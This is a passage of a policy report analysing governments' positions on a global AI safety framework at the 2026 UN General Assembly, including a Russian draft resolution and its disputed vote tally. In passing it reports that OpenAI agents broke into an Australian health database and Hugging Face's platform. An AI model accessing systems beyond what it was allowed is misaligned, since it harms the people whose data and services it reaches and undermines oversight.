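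Managing a risk means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, then choosing safeguards and checking that they work. In a shared framework, countries would do this in ways that others could compare. Guterres gave more detail on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could then learn from one another's accidents instead of facing the same danger alone.

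谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reported in Chinese for Xinhua that Guterres saw no single approach to dealing with AI risks and did not want every country to have the same rules. He asked for common terms and comparable evaluations, and for each country to become better at testing whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. For example, an AI model that is safe in English may give dangerous medical advice in isiZulu, and testers in California might never notice.

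His argument was partly about power. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another reprint from the UN's news service, quotes him as saying that AI is driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" while governments too often "are playing catch-up". If he is right, a state that waits for the technology to settle will negotiate from a weaker position.

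The reports differ on how fast he wanted governments to move. Xinhua reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. allAfrica reported that he called on them to begin discussions. He may well have said both. A year would be quick by UN standards, since just designing the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue had taken about seven months.

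Guterres and South Africa agreed on independent evaluation and incident reporting, and both left the framework's legal form open. Guterres added a deadline, which Nkosi had not given. His proposal was vaguest on oversight, and in these reports he did not say whether the overseers would check companies or governments, or who would appoint them. The Scientific Panel could not provide this oversight under its present mandate. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to decide whether to keep pressing for the framework.

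### A voice and the means to use it: Barbados and DR Congo

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, focused more on who should write the rules than on what they should contain. She told the Assembly on 24 September that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

She had a strong case. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, nearly all in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Those countries import AI systems designed elsewhere and would have to live with rules that others wrote. Channel Africa reported that Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made the same complaint more sharply. He said the Global South could not just become "a destination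 for data centres" while others made the decisions.

Mottley's principle is a test that a treaty, a declaration or a set of technical standards could pass or fail. Negotiations in the General Assembly would pass, because all 193 members can take part. A text that two Nordic governments draft and then open for signature would be less likely to pass, whatever its merits. Barbados agreed with both South African speakers on this point, since Nkosi wanted the commitment to come from the Assembly and Lamola wanted Africa to help shape the rules.

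At Bridgetown, according to 谭's account, she also argued that safety and inclusion belong together, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. This is a good answer to the view that poor countries must choose between safety rules and access to the technology, because the computers and training that inspectors need would also help a country build AI systems.

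More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society attended the summit. It ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, businesses, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mills reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, put the number of GPUs available to researchers and developers in all of Africa at under 1,000. A large AI company may use tens of thousands to train one model.

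According to Xinhua, Mottley said the summit had also called for backing an international effort to make sure that people stay in control of the most advanced models. She may have meant the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, since Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But the Bridgetown document was a call by a mixed gathering, and no government took on a legal duty there.

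The Democratic Republic of Congo made fewer demands for international rules. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said on 23 September, "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." She backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to build AI capacity. Her country is the world's largest producer of cobalt, a metal used in batteries, and she linked AI infrastructure to such minerals, much as Lamola did a day later.

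The 2024 advisory body had recommended a global fund for AI, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. By September 2026 the Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue but not the fund. The Congolese government might see a new promise to develop a framework as less useful than the missing money. Suminwa's position was therefore close to Lamola's speech and to Ramaphosa's wish for sovereign capacity. She did not directly support Nkosi's request, but she said nothing against it.

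### China and Britain: rules from more than one place

China has generally favoured governing AI through the UN, where it led the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, China and the United States took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and the American delegate spoke against any drift towards global governance. In the general debate, Vice-President Han Zheng asked countries to "narrow the digital divide" and make sure everyone benefits from AI.

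Working through the General Assembly suits China well, because China can count on many developing countries there that share its interest in access to technology, and the United States has only one vote. The argument for using the UN is also serious on its merits, because the UN is the only body in which nearly every government already has a seat.

China has also built an alternative. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, most of them poor or middle-income, according to Mills. He writes that it puts technology transfer and development ahead of Western governments' concerns about safety and rights. He also thinks Beijing treats international AI institutions as a way to spread its own model of governance. For a government that needs computing power now, an organisation that offers technology is more attractive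 than years of talks in New York. The founding agreement binds only the countries that join, and the organisation does not depend on the General Assembly.

China and South Africa agreed that global rules should be made at the UN and that developing countries should get help. They differed, at least in public, over the most powerful models. Ramaphosa signed an appeal for mandatory testing before release, but China had not signed it a day after the appeal was launched. China could also turn to its own organisation if UN talks stall or move towards inspections it dislikes.

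The leaders of Britain and Japan wanted common standards but sought them outside the General Assembly. Britain preferred the G20, which it was due to chair in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to use the presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards. G20 leaders adopt declarations by consensus, and the declarations are not legally binding. The United States and China are both members, so a G20 agreement would include the governments with the most influence over frontier AI, but most states would have no part in writing it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, in which Japan and other governments had already produced principles and a code of conduct for generative AI.

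### What each position needed from the Assembly

These governments could have supported one another without agreeing on much. For each position, the table gives the smallest Assembly decision that would roughly have met it.

| Who | Smallest decision that would have met the position | Legal effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa (Nkosi) | A statement committing members to develop a framework | None; a political promise |
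| Türkiye | A mandate to negotiate a convention | None until a state ratifies the result |
| Singapore | A mandate to consider a framework convention and an institution | None until a state ratifies; details come later |
| Signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal | A request to study options for an institution | None |
| Guterres | A decision to open talks, to finish in about a year | Depends on the form that members choose |
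| Barbados | Any negotiation open to all 193 members | Depends on the form that members choose |
| DR Congo | Continued support for the Global Dialogue, and a capacity fund | None, if payments are voluntary |
| China | A process under the UN that gives weight to development | Depends on the form that members choose |

A short Assembly resolution could have covered most of this by opening consultations on a global framework to all members, requesting a report within a year, and listing treaties, institutions and funding as options. Türkiye would have wanted a firmer mandate and DR Congo earlier funding, but neither would have had much reason to oppose the text.

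Governments would have struggled to agree on the framework's purpose. Those that signed the appeal were most worried about powerful models escaping control, and wanted testing and verification. China and DR Congo were mainly concerned that other countries might be left without the technology. South Africa was well placed to write a draft for both camps, because Ramaphosa had called for independent evaluation and investment in developing countries in the same speech, and had then signed the appeal alongside Türkiye and Singapore.

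## Governments that rejected a global framework or feared its effects

A draft that combined testing with investment would still have met resistance. The United States and Argentina opposed global control of AI on principle. Nigeria, India and Pakistan wanted a say in how the world governs AI but were wary of rules that would limit what they could build. None of the five countries appears to have been responding to Nkosi, though their arguments apply to what he asked for.

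### The American case against global control

On 22 September, the day SAnews published Nkosi's interview, Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). This position was at least a year old. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025. The United States had not changed its position after the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which alarmed many other governments.

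Trump's main reason was economic. He expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he said that whoever masters it first wins. His argument implies that the leading country should refuse international controls that would slow it. He did not deny all risk, since Global Times reports that he also promised to watch the technology closely and keep the American lead "safely and responsibly".

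Some rules would slow a company down very little, such as having to report a break-in, but a long test before every release could take a lot of time. The idea of a race can also be an argument for an agreement, because countries rushing only out of fear of one another could all slow down together. But each would need a way to check on the others, and a government that doubts it could catch a rival cheating has good reason to refuse to join.

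Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to address this difficulty when he briefed the Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. Governments would still have to build those systems and let foreigners use them. Supporters of safeguards mostly agreed with Trump about growth. Channel Africa reports that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said countries "must not close the door to innovation", but he wanted safeguards based on scientific evidence.

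Trump also attacked the people warning about AI, saying they were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Kovac points out that Trump's description of climate change as a hoax is false. Even if he had been right about the climate, that would be little reason to dismiss warnings about AI, because some of the loudest now come from the people who build it. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

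### Existing powers and distrust of the UN

Trump's government was willing to control AI companies itself but did not want an international body to do so. After Amodei's essay appeared, Trump wrote on social media that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, and that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. It had used its power against Anthropic. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of its Mythos model.

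Relying on American powers is a problem because American AI systems can do damage abroad. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Washington could punish OpenAI, but Australia has no say in whether it does. Australia could set conditions for selling AI models in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian database from a computer in any country. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

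Trump also questioned the UN's purpose and complained that it writes strongly worded letters but never follows them up, according to UN News' *US President Trump criticizes UN, NATO and climate ‘hoax’* (2025). Yet when his government voted against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, it complained that the UN was doing too much. The two complaints are consistent if the government feared that the UN would write rules that law-abiding countries would follow and others would ignore.

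France, which organised the Council meeting, defended the UN's role by arguing that AI is a matter for the Security Council because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. But the United States has a veto there, and the argument gives little reason to think that the General Assembly, where Nkosi wanted the commitment, could run a framework.

Kratsios made the point most relevant to Nkosi's request when he warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The fear is that each step makes the next harder to refuse, even though no single step looks like control. Recent events give this some support. Governments promised a panel and a dialogue in 2024, created both in 2025, and have already agreed to seek "common understandings" in 2027. A promise to develop a framework would have been a natural next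 step.

As supporters can point out, governments had to agree at each step and could still stay out of any treaty. But a government that wants to stop at discussion is better off refusing to commit to a framework than waiting for the treaty.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, answered Kratsios by saying that the companies' own leaders were telling governments "in stark terms" that nobody could leave it to them to prevent disaster, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Kratsios did not accept that worries about control justified a new global structure, and instead offered "allies and partners" a share in the technology's benefits.

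The US government was willing to cooperate on a smaller scale. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. The US government could apparently accept an agreement with its main rival on a specific danger, but not a general system in which all 193 UN members had a say.

### Milei and the power to forbid

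Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly on 23 September that government control over AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Jahangir and Hendrix quote him promising not to regulate "preemptively" and offering tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents.

Trump objected to foreigners controlling American AI, whereas Milei opposed any government control of it. His argument is stronger against a global regulator, because an inventor whom one country turns away can try another, but nobody could escape a worldwide ban. A mistaken ban would also be hard to notice, because no country would have the banned product for comparison.

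Supporters of global rules reply that a few unelected people already hold great power over AI. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and called for democratic governments to shape them. Bengio listed concentration of power among the three main threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Milei could answer that a regulator, unlike a company, can forbid competitors to build something better. This is a fair point where newcomers can enter the market, but it is weaker for frontier models, which need enormous computing power.

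Without rules made in advance, a country could wait until something goes wrong and then make the AI developer pay, as it can with manufacturers of most products. That works if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company has enough money to compensate them. Both conditions might fail after an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help. Milei's limited liability could make this worse if he meant a cap on what a company owes its victims, because the company would have less reason to be careful. He may have meant only that owners would not lose their homes when a company run with AI agents fails, which is already how ordinary companies work.

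### What Nigeria, India and Pakistan wanted

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, sounded at first like Trump when he read President Bola Tinubu's statement on 24 September: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against how it could help healthcare, education, farming, government and productivity. Delaying useful AI also harms a country with too few doctors and teachers.

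But in the words quoted, Shettima complained about what common rules would be for and did not reject the rules themselves. Nigeria belongs to the Group of 77 and China, which had asked for international frameworks. A framework that dealt only with disasters would offer Nigeria very little of what he had listed.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. On this view, countries have different goals and should build and use AI accordingly, and a single global rulebook would favour the priorities of whoever wrote it. Jaishankar also said AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, so India probably expects to supply other countries with AI as well as use it at home.

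India did not object to rules as such. A year earlier, the Indian diplomat Sibi George had told the Security Council that Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted AI governance and standards that address risks, build trust and promote innovation. George added that they should take account of interdependence across borders (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). India could accept common standards on those terms, but it would find it much harder to accept an international licence that could stop an Indian company from releasing its own model.

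Pakistan made the fullest argument, and it asked for more control than many supporters of a framework did. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must stay in control at every stage of AI design and development, and must limit how fast future capabilities grow. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reports that he called for guardrails, regulations and governance frameworks.

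He then warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries and companies set the speed of the most advanced work while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing gaps will widen and a safety policy could become a way of excluding countries from the technology. Since everyone bears the risks of uncontrolled AI, he did not want "a handful of companies or capitals" to decide how to manage them. He wanted UN forums open to every country.

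Pakistan had made a similar argument a year earlier. In The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025), Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, wants a ban on applications without meaningful human control, but also warns that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly". Dar's 2026 argument therefore supports Nkosi's choice of the General Assembly and counts against rules that a small group of rich countries writes and asks everyone else to follow.

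The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for what Pakistan fears, though Dar is not reported to have mentioned it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including France, and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan never joined it. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, told the same Council meeting that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. To the Indian and Pakistani governments, that comparison may suggest a system in which the first countries to develop AI keep their advantage.

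### How a duty to test could shut a country out

Neither Shettima nor Jaishankar explained how safety rules might hold their countries back, and Dar spoke only of "restrictions". The most likely way is through costs that do not shrink with the size of the company. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid takes the same specialists and much the same computing time whether the model has ten thousand users or a billion. A large company can spread that cost over far more sales than a small one.

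A licence adds delay because the company cannot sell anything until an official has read the results. If the approved laboratories are all in rich countries, foreign applicants may also wait longer and pay for travel and translation. These delays and costs can arise even if nobody intends to discriminate against poor countries.

The suspicion of gatekeeping grows when large companies ask for the rules themselves. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei wanted common standards for testing. Both run companies that could easily pay for the tests. They may be sincere about the danger, and Amodei had asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down. But the standards they proposed could protect their companies even if they also made the world safer.

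Suppose that a company in Kano, in northern Nigeria, sells an AI assistant that answers questions from nurses and farmers in Hausa. Its 30 employees took a model that anyone can download and trained it further on Hausa text and local medical guidance. The company earns $2 million a year, spends $1.8 million and brings out a new version every six months. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

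Governments then agree that any model able to write working attack software must pass a full safety test at an approved laboratory before its release. The downloaded model has that ability, so the Hausa version does too, although no nurse will ever use the ability. At $300,000 per test, two tests a year cost the company $600,000, turning its $200,000 profit into a $400,000 loss. A foreign company that earns $20 billion and tests ten versions a year pays $3 million, or 0.015% of its revenue.

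The Kano company could survive by releasing only one new version every two years, while its foreign competitor released twenty. Or it could give up its own model and rent the competitor's, which has already passed. The nurses would still get answers, perhaps good ones, but the company would no longer develop AI, and its supplier could raise the price or end the service. This could happen even though nobody has forbidden Nigeria to build models and both companies face the same duty.

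The result depends heavily on how governments design the duty.

| Design of the duty | Yearly cost to the Kano company | Share of its revenue | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $0 | 0% | $200,000 profit |
| Full test of each version, two versions a year | $600,000 | 30% | $400,000 loss |
| Full test of each version, one version every two years | $150,000 on average | 7.5% | $50,000 profit |
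| The original developer pays for the full test; the Kano company pays $20,000 for each test of its own changes, twice a year | $40,000 | 2% | $160,000 profit |
| A public laboratory does the full tests without charge | $0 | 0% | $200,000 profit |

Splitting the test between the original developer and the Kano company looks like the best compromise. The small company would still carry some of the burden, which is reasonable because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. But this works only if the original developer keeps letting people download its models. If safety rules ended that practice, the Kano company would have nothing to build on. At the Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, whose availability could matter more to a company like this one than the test fee.

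Governments could instead exempt every company below a certain size. This would be simple, but a company with 30 employees and little revenue can still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what the model can do is safer, but it puts latecomers at a disadvantage. Small developers tend to reach a given level of ability after the leaders, so they would have to pay for tests to release models as capable as those the leaders released before the rule existed.

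The Finnish and Norwegian appeal covers only frontier models, so it probably wouldn't apply to the Kano company, at least at first. The appeal alone is therefore weak evidence for the fear of gatekeeping, which is mainly about how far such duties might later spread.

### Whether South Africa's pairing answers the fear

Ramaphosa's five elements paired safeguards with investment in sovereign AI capacity. France's Macron similarly wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, as well as the ability to audit models, according to Global Times. Both leaders assumed that a country needs some technology of its own before it can judge anyone else's.

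Whether this would help the Kano company depends on what the money buys. A national computing centre would make the Hausa model cheaper to train, but the test would still cost $300,000. If the investment also paid for an approved laboratory in Nigeria, the company could have its model tested nearby, for less, by people who read Hausa. Other countries would also have to accept the laboratory's results, or the company would need a second test before selling to Hausa speakers in Niger. Ramaphosa called for investment, but his reported remarks did not mention countries accepting one another's test results.

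His wish for "simultaneous" investment would also be hard to meet. A parliament can make testing compulsory within months, but building a data centre and training staff take years, so Nigeria could expect to face the requirement well before it had either.

Investment addresses only half of Pakistan's problem. Dar feared that others would set the pace, and a country can own plenty of computers without having any influence over the rules. Ramaphosa made his proposal to BRICS, which Pakistan does not belong to. Nkosi's request would have given Pakistan a seat in the negotiations, but it did not mention investment. A single South African draft that included both investment and a seat in the negotiations would have come close to meeting Dar's conditions.

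India has a large technology industry and needs outside investment less than Nigeria does. It was concerned about freedom of choice, which an offer of "sovereign" capacity supports but mandatory safeguards limit. The offer and the safeguards are most compatible if the framework defines what a safe model must not do and lets each country decide how to check. Guterres's proposal in Bridgetown came close to this.

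South Africa's offer would also have competed with Kratsios's promise to share American technology and with China's new organisation, which Pakistan had helped to found. But a country that relied on either would still depend on a foreign supplier.

South Africa could have made its offer more credible by making developing countries' duties depend on the help they received. A draft could have said, for example, that ordinary models from these countries would not need full testing until an approved laboratory opened in their region. The exemption would have to exclude models that might help someone make a biological weapon. Until the laboratory opened, testers abroad would have to examine those models, and someone other than the small developer would have to pay them.

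## What the General Assembly produced

By early December 2026 the General Assembly had not issued the statement Nkosi wanted. High-level week ended without an Assembly text on AI, and the Security Council's discussion of frontier AI that week had no formal outcome. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports the existing Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue but does not commit governments to developing a framework.

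### High-level week

The general debate closed on 28 September with a speech by the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. 尚 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* that, by Rahman's count, speakers came from 194 delegations and included 113 heads of state or government. Rahman called AI a central topic of the debate and said more delegations had raised it than had raised climate change or human rights. He also asked members to make sure technological change serves humanity.

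Those were the president's own words, and no government has to act on them. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, put peace above every other theme of the debate. Rahman heard a common conviction in the speeches that the UN remains indispensable, which falls well short of an agreement on AI.

None of the high-level meetings 尚 lists for the week was about AI, so leaders had no negotiated draft to adopt. The closest thing to a collective text was the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which its signatories issued outside the Assembly. The narrow deal on AI incidents was only between the United States and China.

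### The Security Council's briefing on 23 September

As chair of the Security Council in September, France called a ministerial meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's platform two months earlier.

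Some of the briefers' proposals were specific enough to go into a resolution. Xinhua reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

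The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came close to Nkosi's request. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, he urged countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. He added that international dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Two months later, Russia's own draft did not meet that condition.

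The reports of the meeting mention no resolution or presidential statement, and a briefing does not have to end in one. The Council can agree on a text when its members want to, however. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members were set to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September, their first on the subject in five years. They had reportedly held tense talks, partly over new language on technology.

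A presidential statement would have needed the agreement of the United States, which had just warned the Council against any drift towards global governance. Even if the Council had agreed on a statement, it would not have been the one Nkosi asked for, because it would have come from the Council's fifteen members, which did not include South Africa.

### The Russian draft

Russia's text on AI in the Second Committee had four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The American-led Assembly resolution on AI of March 2024 had more than 120.

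According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026), the 13-paragraph draft is meant to review the first yearly cycle of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that member states support both bodies. A resolution would let governments decide what the first year had achieved without the companies and civil society groups that join the Dialogue. This fits what Russia had told the Security Council.

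Accounts of the draft differ slightly on the role it gives the UN. RAPSI, which relies on the Russian mission in New York, writes that the draft confirms the UN's "central coordinating role" in the global discussion of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release, describes a more modest role, in which the UN would bring countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI in development. A coordinator could try to steer what other organisations do, while a convenor mostly hosts the discussion, but neither role includes making rules.

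Much of the rest of RAPSI concerns development, including building countries' technological capacity, transferring technology, preserving cultural and linguistic diversity, strengthening "digital sovereignty" and narrowing the digital divide. The Russian mission said that no single text had previously brought these provisions together with the support of most states that want to develop their own digital capabilities. That claim is hard to check because the mission did not say which states it was counting.

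The draft also requires respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms throughout the life cycle of AI systems, Kommersant reports. This wording nearly matches that of the March 2024 resolution, so it should have been easy for Western governments to accept. The draft leaves out military uses of AI, as the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue did.

### What Russia changed during the talks

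Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the committee before the vote that his delegation had worked hard to meet other governments' concerns. According to RAPSI, he complained that the draft created parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, and paid too much attention to open-source technology.

The complaint about parallel negotiations mainly concerned timing. If a December 2026 resolution settled points that governments were due to discuss in the May 2027 consultations, the governments that had won the vote would enter those consultations with an advantage.

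Selective quotation matters because governments never negotiated the co-chairs' summary. Once a resolution quotes a sentence from it, that sentence becomes the Assembly's own language, and diplomats can cite it in later talks as something members have agreed. Whoever chooses the sentences can therefore turn one side's points into agreed positions without bargaining over them.

The dispute over open-source AI was about substance. Small developers in poorer countries often depend on open models, so they have more to gain from a UN recommendation to promote open models than a company that sells access to a closed one.

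Chumakov said Russia had removed the most problematic passages and accepted proposals from several regional groups, while keeping the focus on developing countries. The changes did not persuade the main opponents.

### When the committee voted, and how many abstained

The committee almost certainly voted on 24 November. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported the result at 06:31 Moscow time on 25 November, when it was still 22:31 on 24 November in New York. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, the date of the UN press release.

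A second press release, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers a separate batch that the committee approved on 24 November and appeared at 15:44 New York time, so the vote on AI probably came later that afternoon.

All the reports give 79 votes in favour and 57 against, but EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions and the Russian reports give 42. One way to check the abstention count is to compare how many states took part in the votes EconoTimes reports from the same batch.

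| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, figures in EconoTimes | 79 | 57 | 47 | 183 |
| AI governance, figures in Russian reports | 79 | 57 | 42 | 178 |
| International trade and development | 134 | 3 | 47 | 184 |
| Sand and dust storms | 179 | 3 | 1 | 183 |
| Amendment that the committee rejected before the trade vote | 50 | 110 | 5 | 165 |

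If the AI vote had 47 abstentions, its turnout equals that of the dust storms vote and is one below that of the trade vote. This makes 47 more likely to be the correct figure but doesn't prove it. Delegates enter and leave between votes, as the low turnout on the amendment shows, and the trade vote also had 47 abstentions, so someone could have copied the number from one vote to the other.

The larger number of reports giving 42 adds little support for that figure, because RAPSI, Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and the other Russian reports all rely on Chumakov, who spoke soon after the vote. The figure of 47 comes from an account of the UN's press release.

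On either count, 58% of the states voting for or against the draft supported it, but they made up only 41% of the UN's members. More states opposed it or abstained than voted for it.

The committee held recorded votes on 21 of the 25 drafts in the two batches, often because the United States objected, so a vote did not by itself indicate wide opposition. For example, the United States voted against the text on dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran, and only two other states joined it. On AI, 56 other governments sided with the United States.

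RAPSI, Kommersant and Sputnik all expected the full Assembly to take up the draft in December. No report of a vote had appeared by 5 December, so the text was still a committee recommendation. The committee had approved it by a margin of 22 votes. To defeat it in the full Assembly, opponents would need 12 supporters to change sides or 23 abstaining states to vote against it. Shifts that large are rare between the committee and the Assembly.

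### Why governments opposed or supported the draft

The American delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, EconoTimes reports. It was probably referring to the passages on open-source technology, since Chumakov had mentioned complaints about them. The US government rejects global governance of AI altogether, but this narrower objection could also appeal to governments that do not share that view.

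Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. This is partly circular, because Britain's own opposition was one reason for that. It is still a serious point about the Panel and the Dialogue, the two bodies the draft was meant to help. The Assembly had created both without any member calling for a vote, so a resolution in their favour that 57 states oppose could make them look more disputed than before.

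Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and that its sponsors were trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had held substantive talks. EconoTimes does not identify the commitment or the process, but the process was probably the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against, but EconoTimes does not give their reasons.

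Among the more sympathetic governments, Cuba said developing countries need a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue.

Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that developing countries, particularly the least developed, would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. The meeting will last two days in New York, and a small ministry may have to choose between sending its only AI specialist and paying for something at home.

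Chumakov, however, said the opposition came from states that did not want the text to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern that a few companies and countries hold most of the technology. He considered the procedural complaints pretexts for delay. According to Sputnik, he said this was clearest in the discussions of technology sharing and development assistance.

This may be partly true. Few governments would tell a room full of developing countries that they dislike technology transfer, and a procedural objection lets them avoid saying so. But Mexico had a similar worry about the existing mandates and still voted for the draft, so the worry was not merely an excuse for voting no. Chumakov also said that Russia had not set out to split the consensus on AI, but Russia could have withdrawn or postponed the draft, as sponsors sometimes do, once it was clear that dozens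 of governments would oppose it.

The draft may also have lost votes because of who sponsored it. Ukraine had already abstained in February over Russia's nominee to the Scientific Panel. Russia's conduct elsewhere does not appear among the reasons given in the press, but it probably played some part.

The vote is a poor measure of how many states want a global framework. Only two states had voted against the Panel's members in February, so at least 55 of the 57 opponents in November had not opposed the Panel then. They included Norway, which had just helped launch an appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models. The 79 supporters endorsed the existing bodies and more help for developing countries, and a government could want both without wanting new rules.

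### How South Africa voted

South Africa did not co-sponsor the draft. The press reports do not say how it voted or whether it explained its vote. The only African governments they name are Burkina Faso, a co-sponsor, and Zambia, which abstained.

South Africa's membership of the Group of 77 and China does not show how it voted either, because developing countries were divided. The group has more than 130 members, so even if all 79 supporters were members, more than 50 others abstained, opposed the draft or stayed away.

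South Africa had partners on both sides of the vote. Russia, the main sponsor, is a fellow BRICS member. Norway, which voted against, was a partner on the inequality panel and the frontier AI appeal. South Africa could plausibly have voted in favour because of the draft's emphasis on capacity, or abstained to avoid offending either partner.

The UN will eventually publish a list of the Second Committee's decisions for this session, which should settle how South Africa voted and how many states abstained. The list for the previous session includes the states on each side of every recorded vote and the delegations that later said they had meant to vote differently (United Nations, 2025).

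An explanation of vote would be more informative than the vote. A delegation can support a draft and say from the floor that the Assembly should go further, much as Mexico voted yes and added a condition. South Africa could have used an explanation of vote to repeat Nkosi's request to the whole membership. It may have done so unreported, since EconoTimes summarises only some of the speeches.

### The draft compared with the request

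Nkosi's request was short, so it is fairly easy to set the draft beside it.

| Question | What Nkosi asked for | What the Russian draft offers |
|---|---|---|
| Who would speak? | The General Assembly | The Second Committee so far; the full Assembly if it adopts the text |
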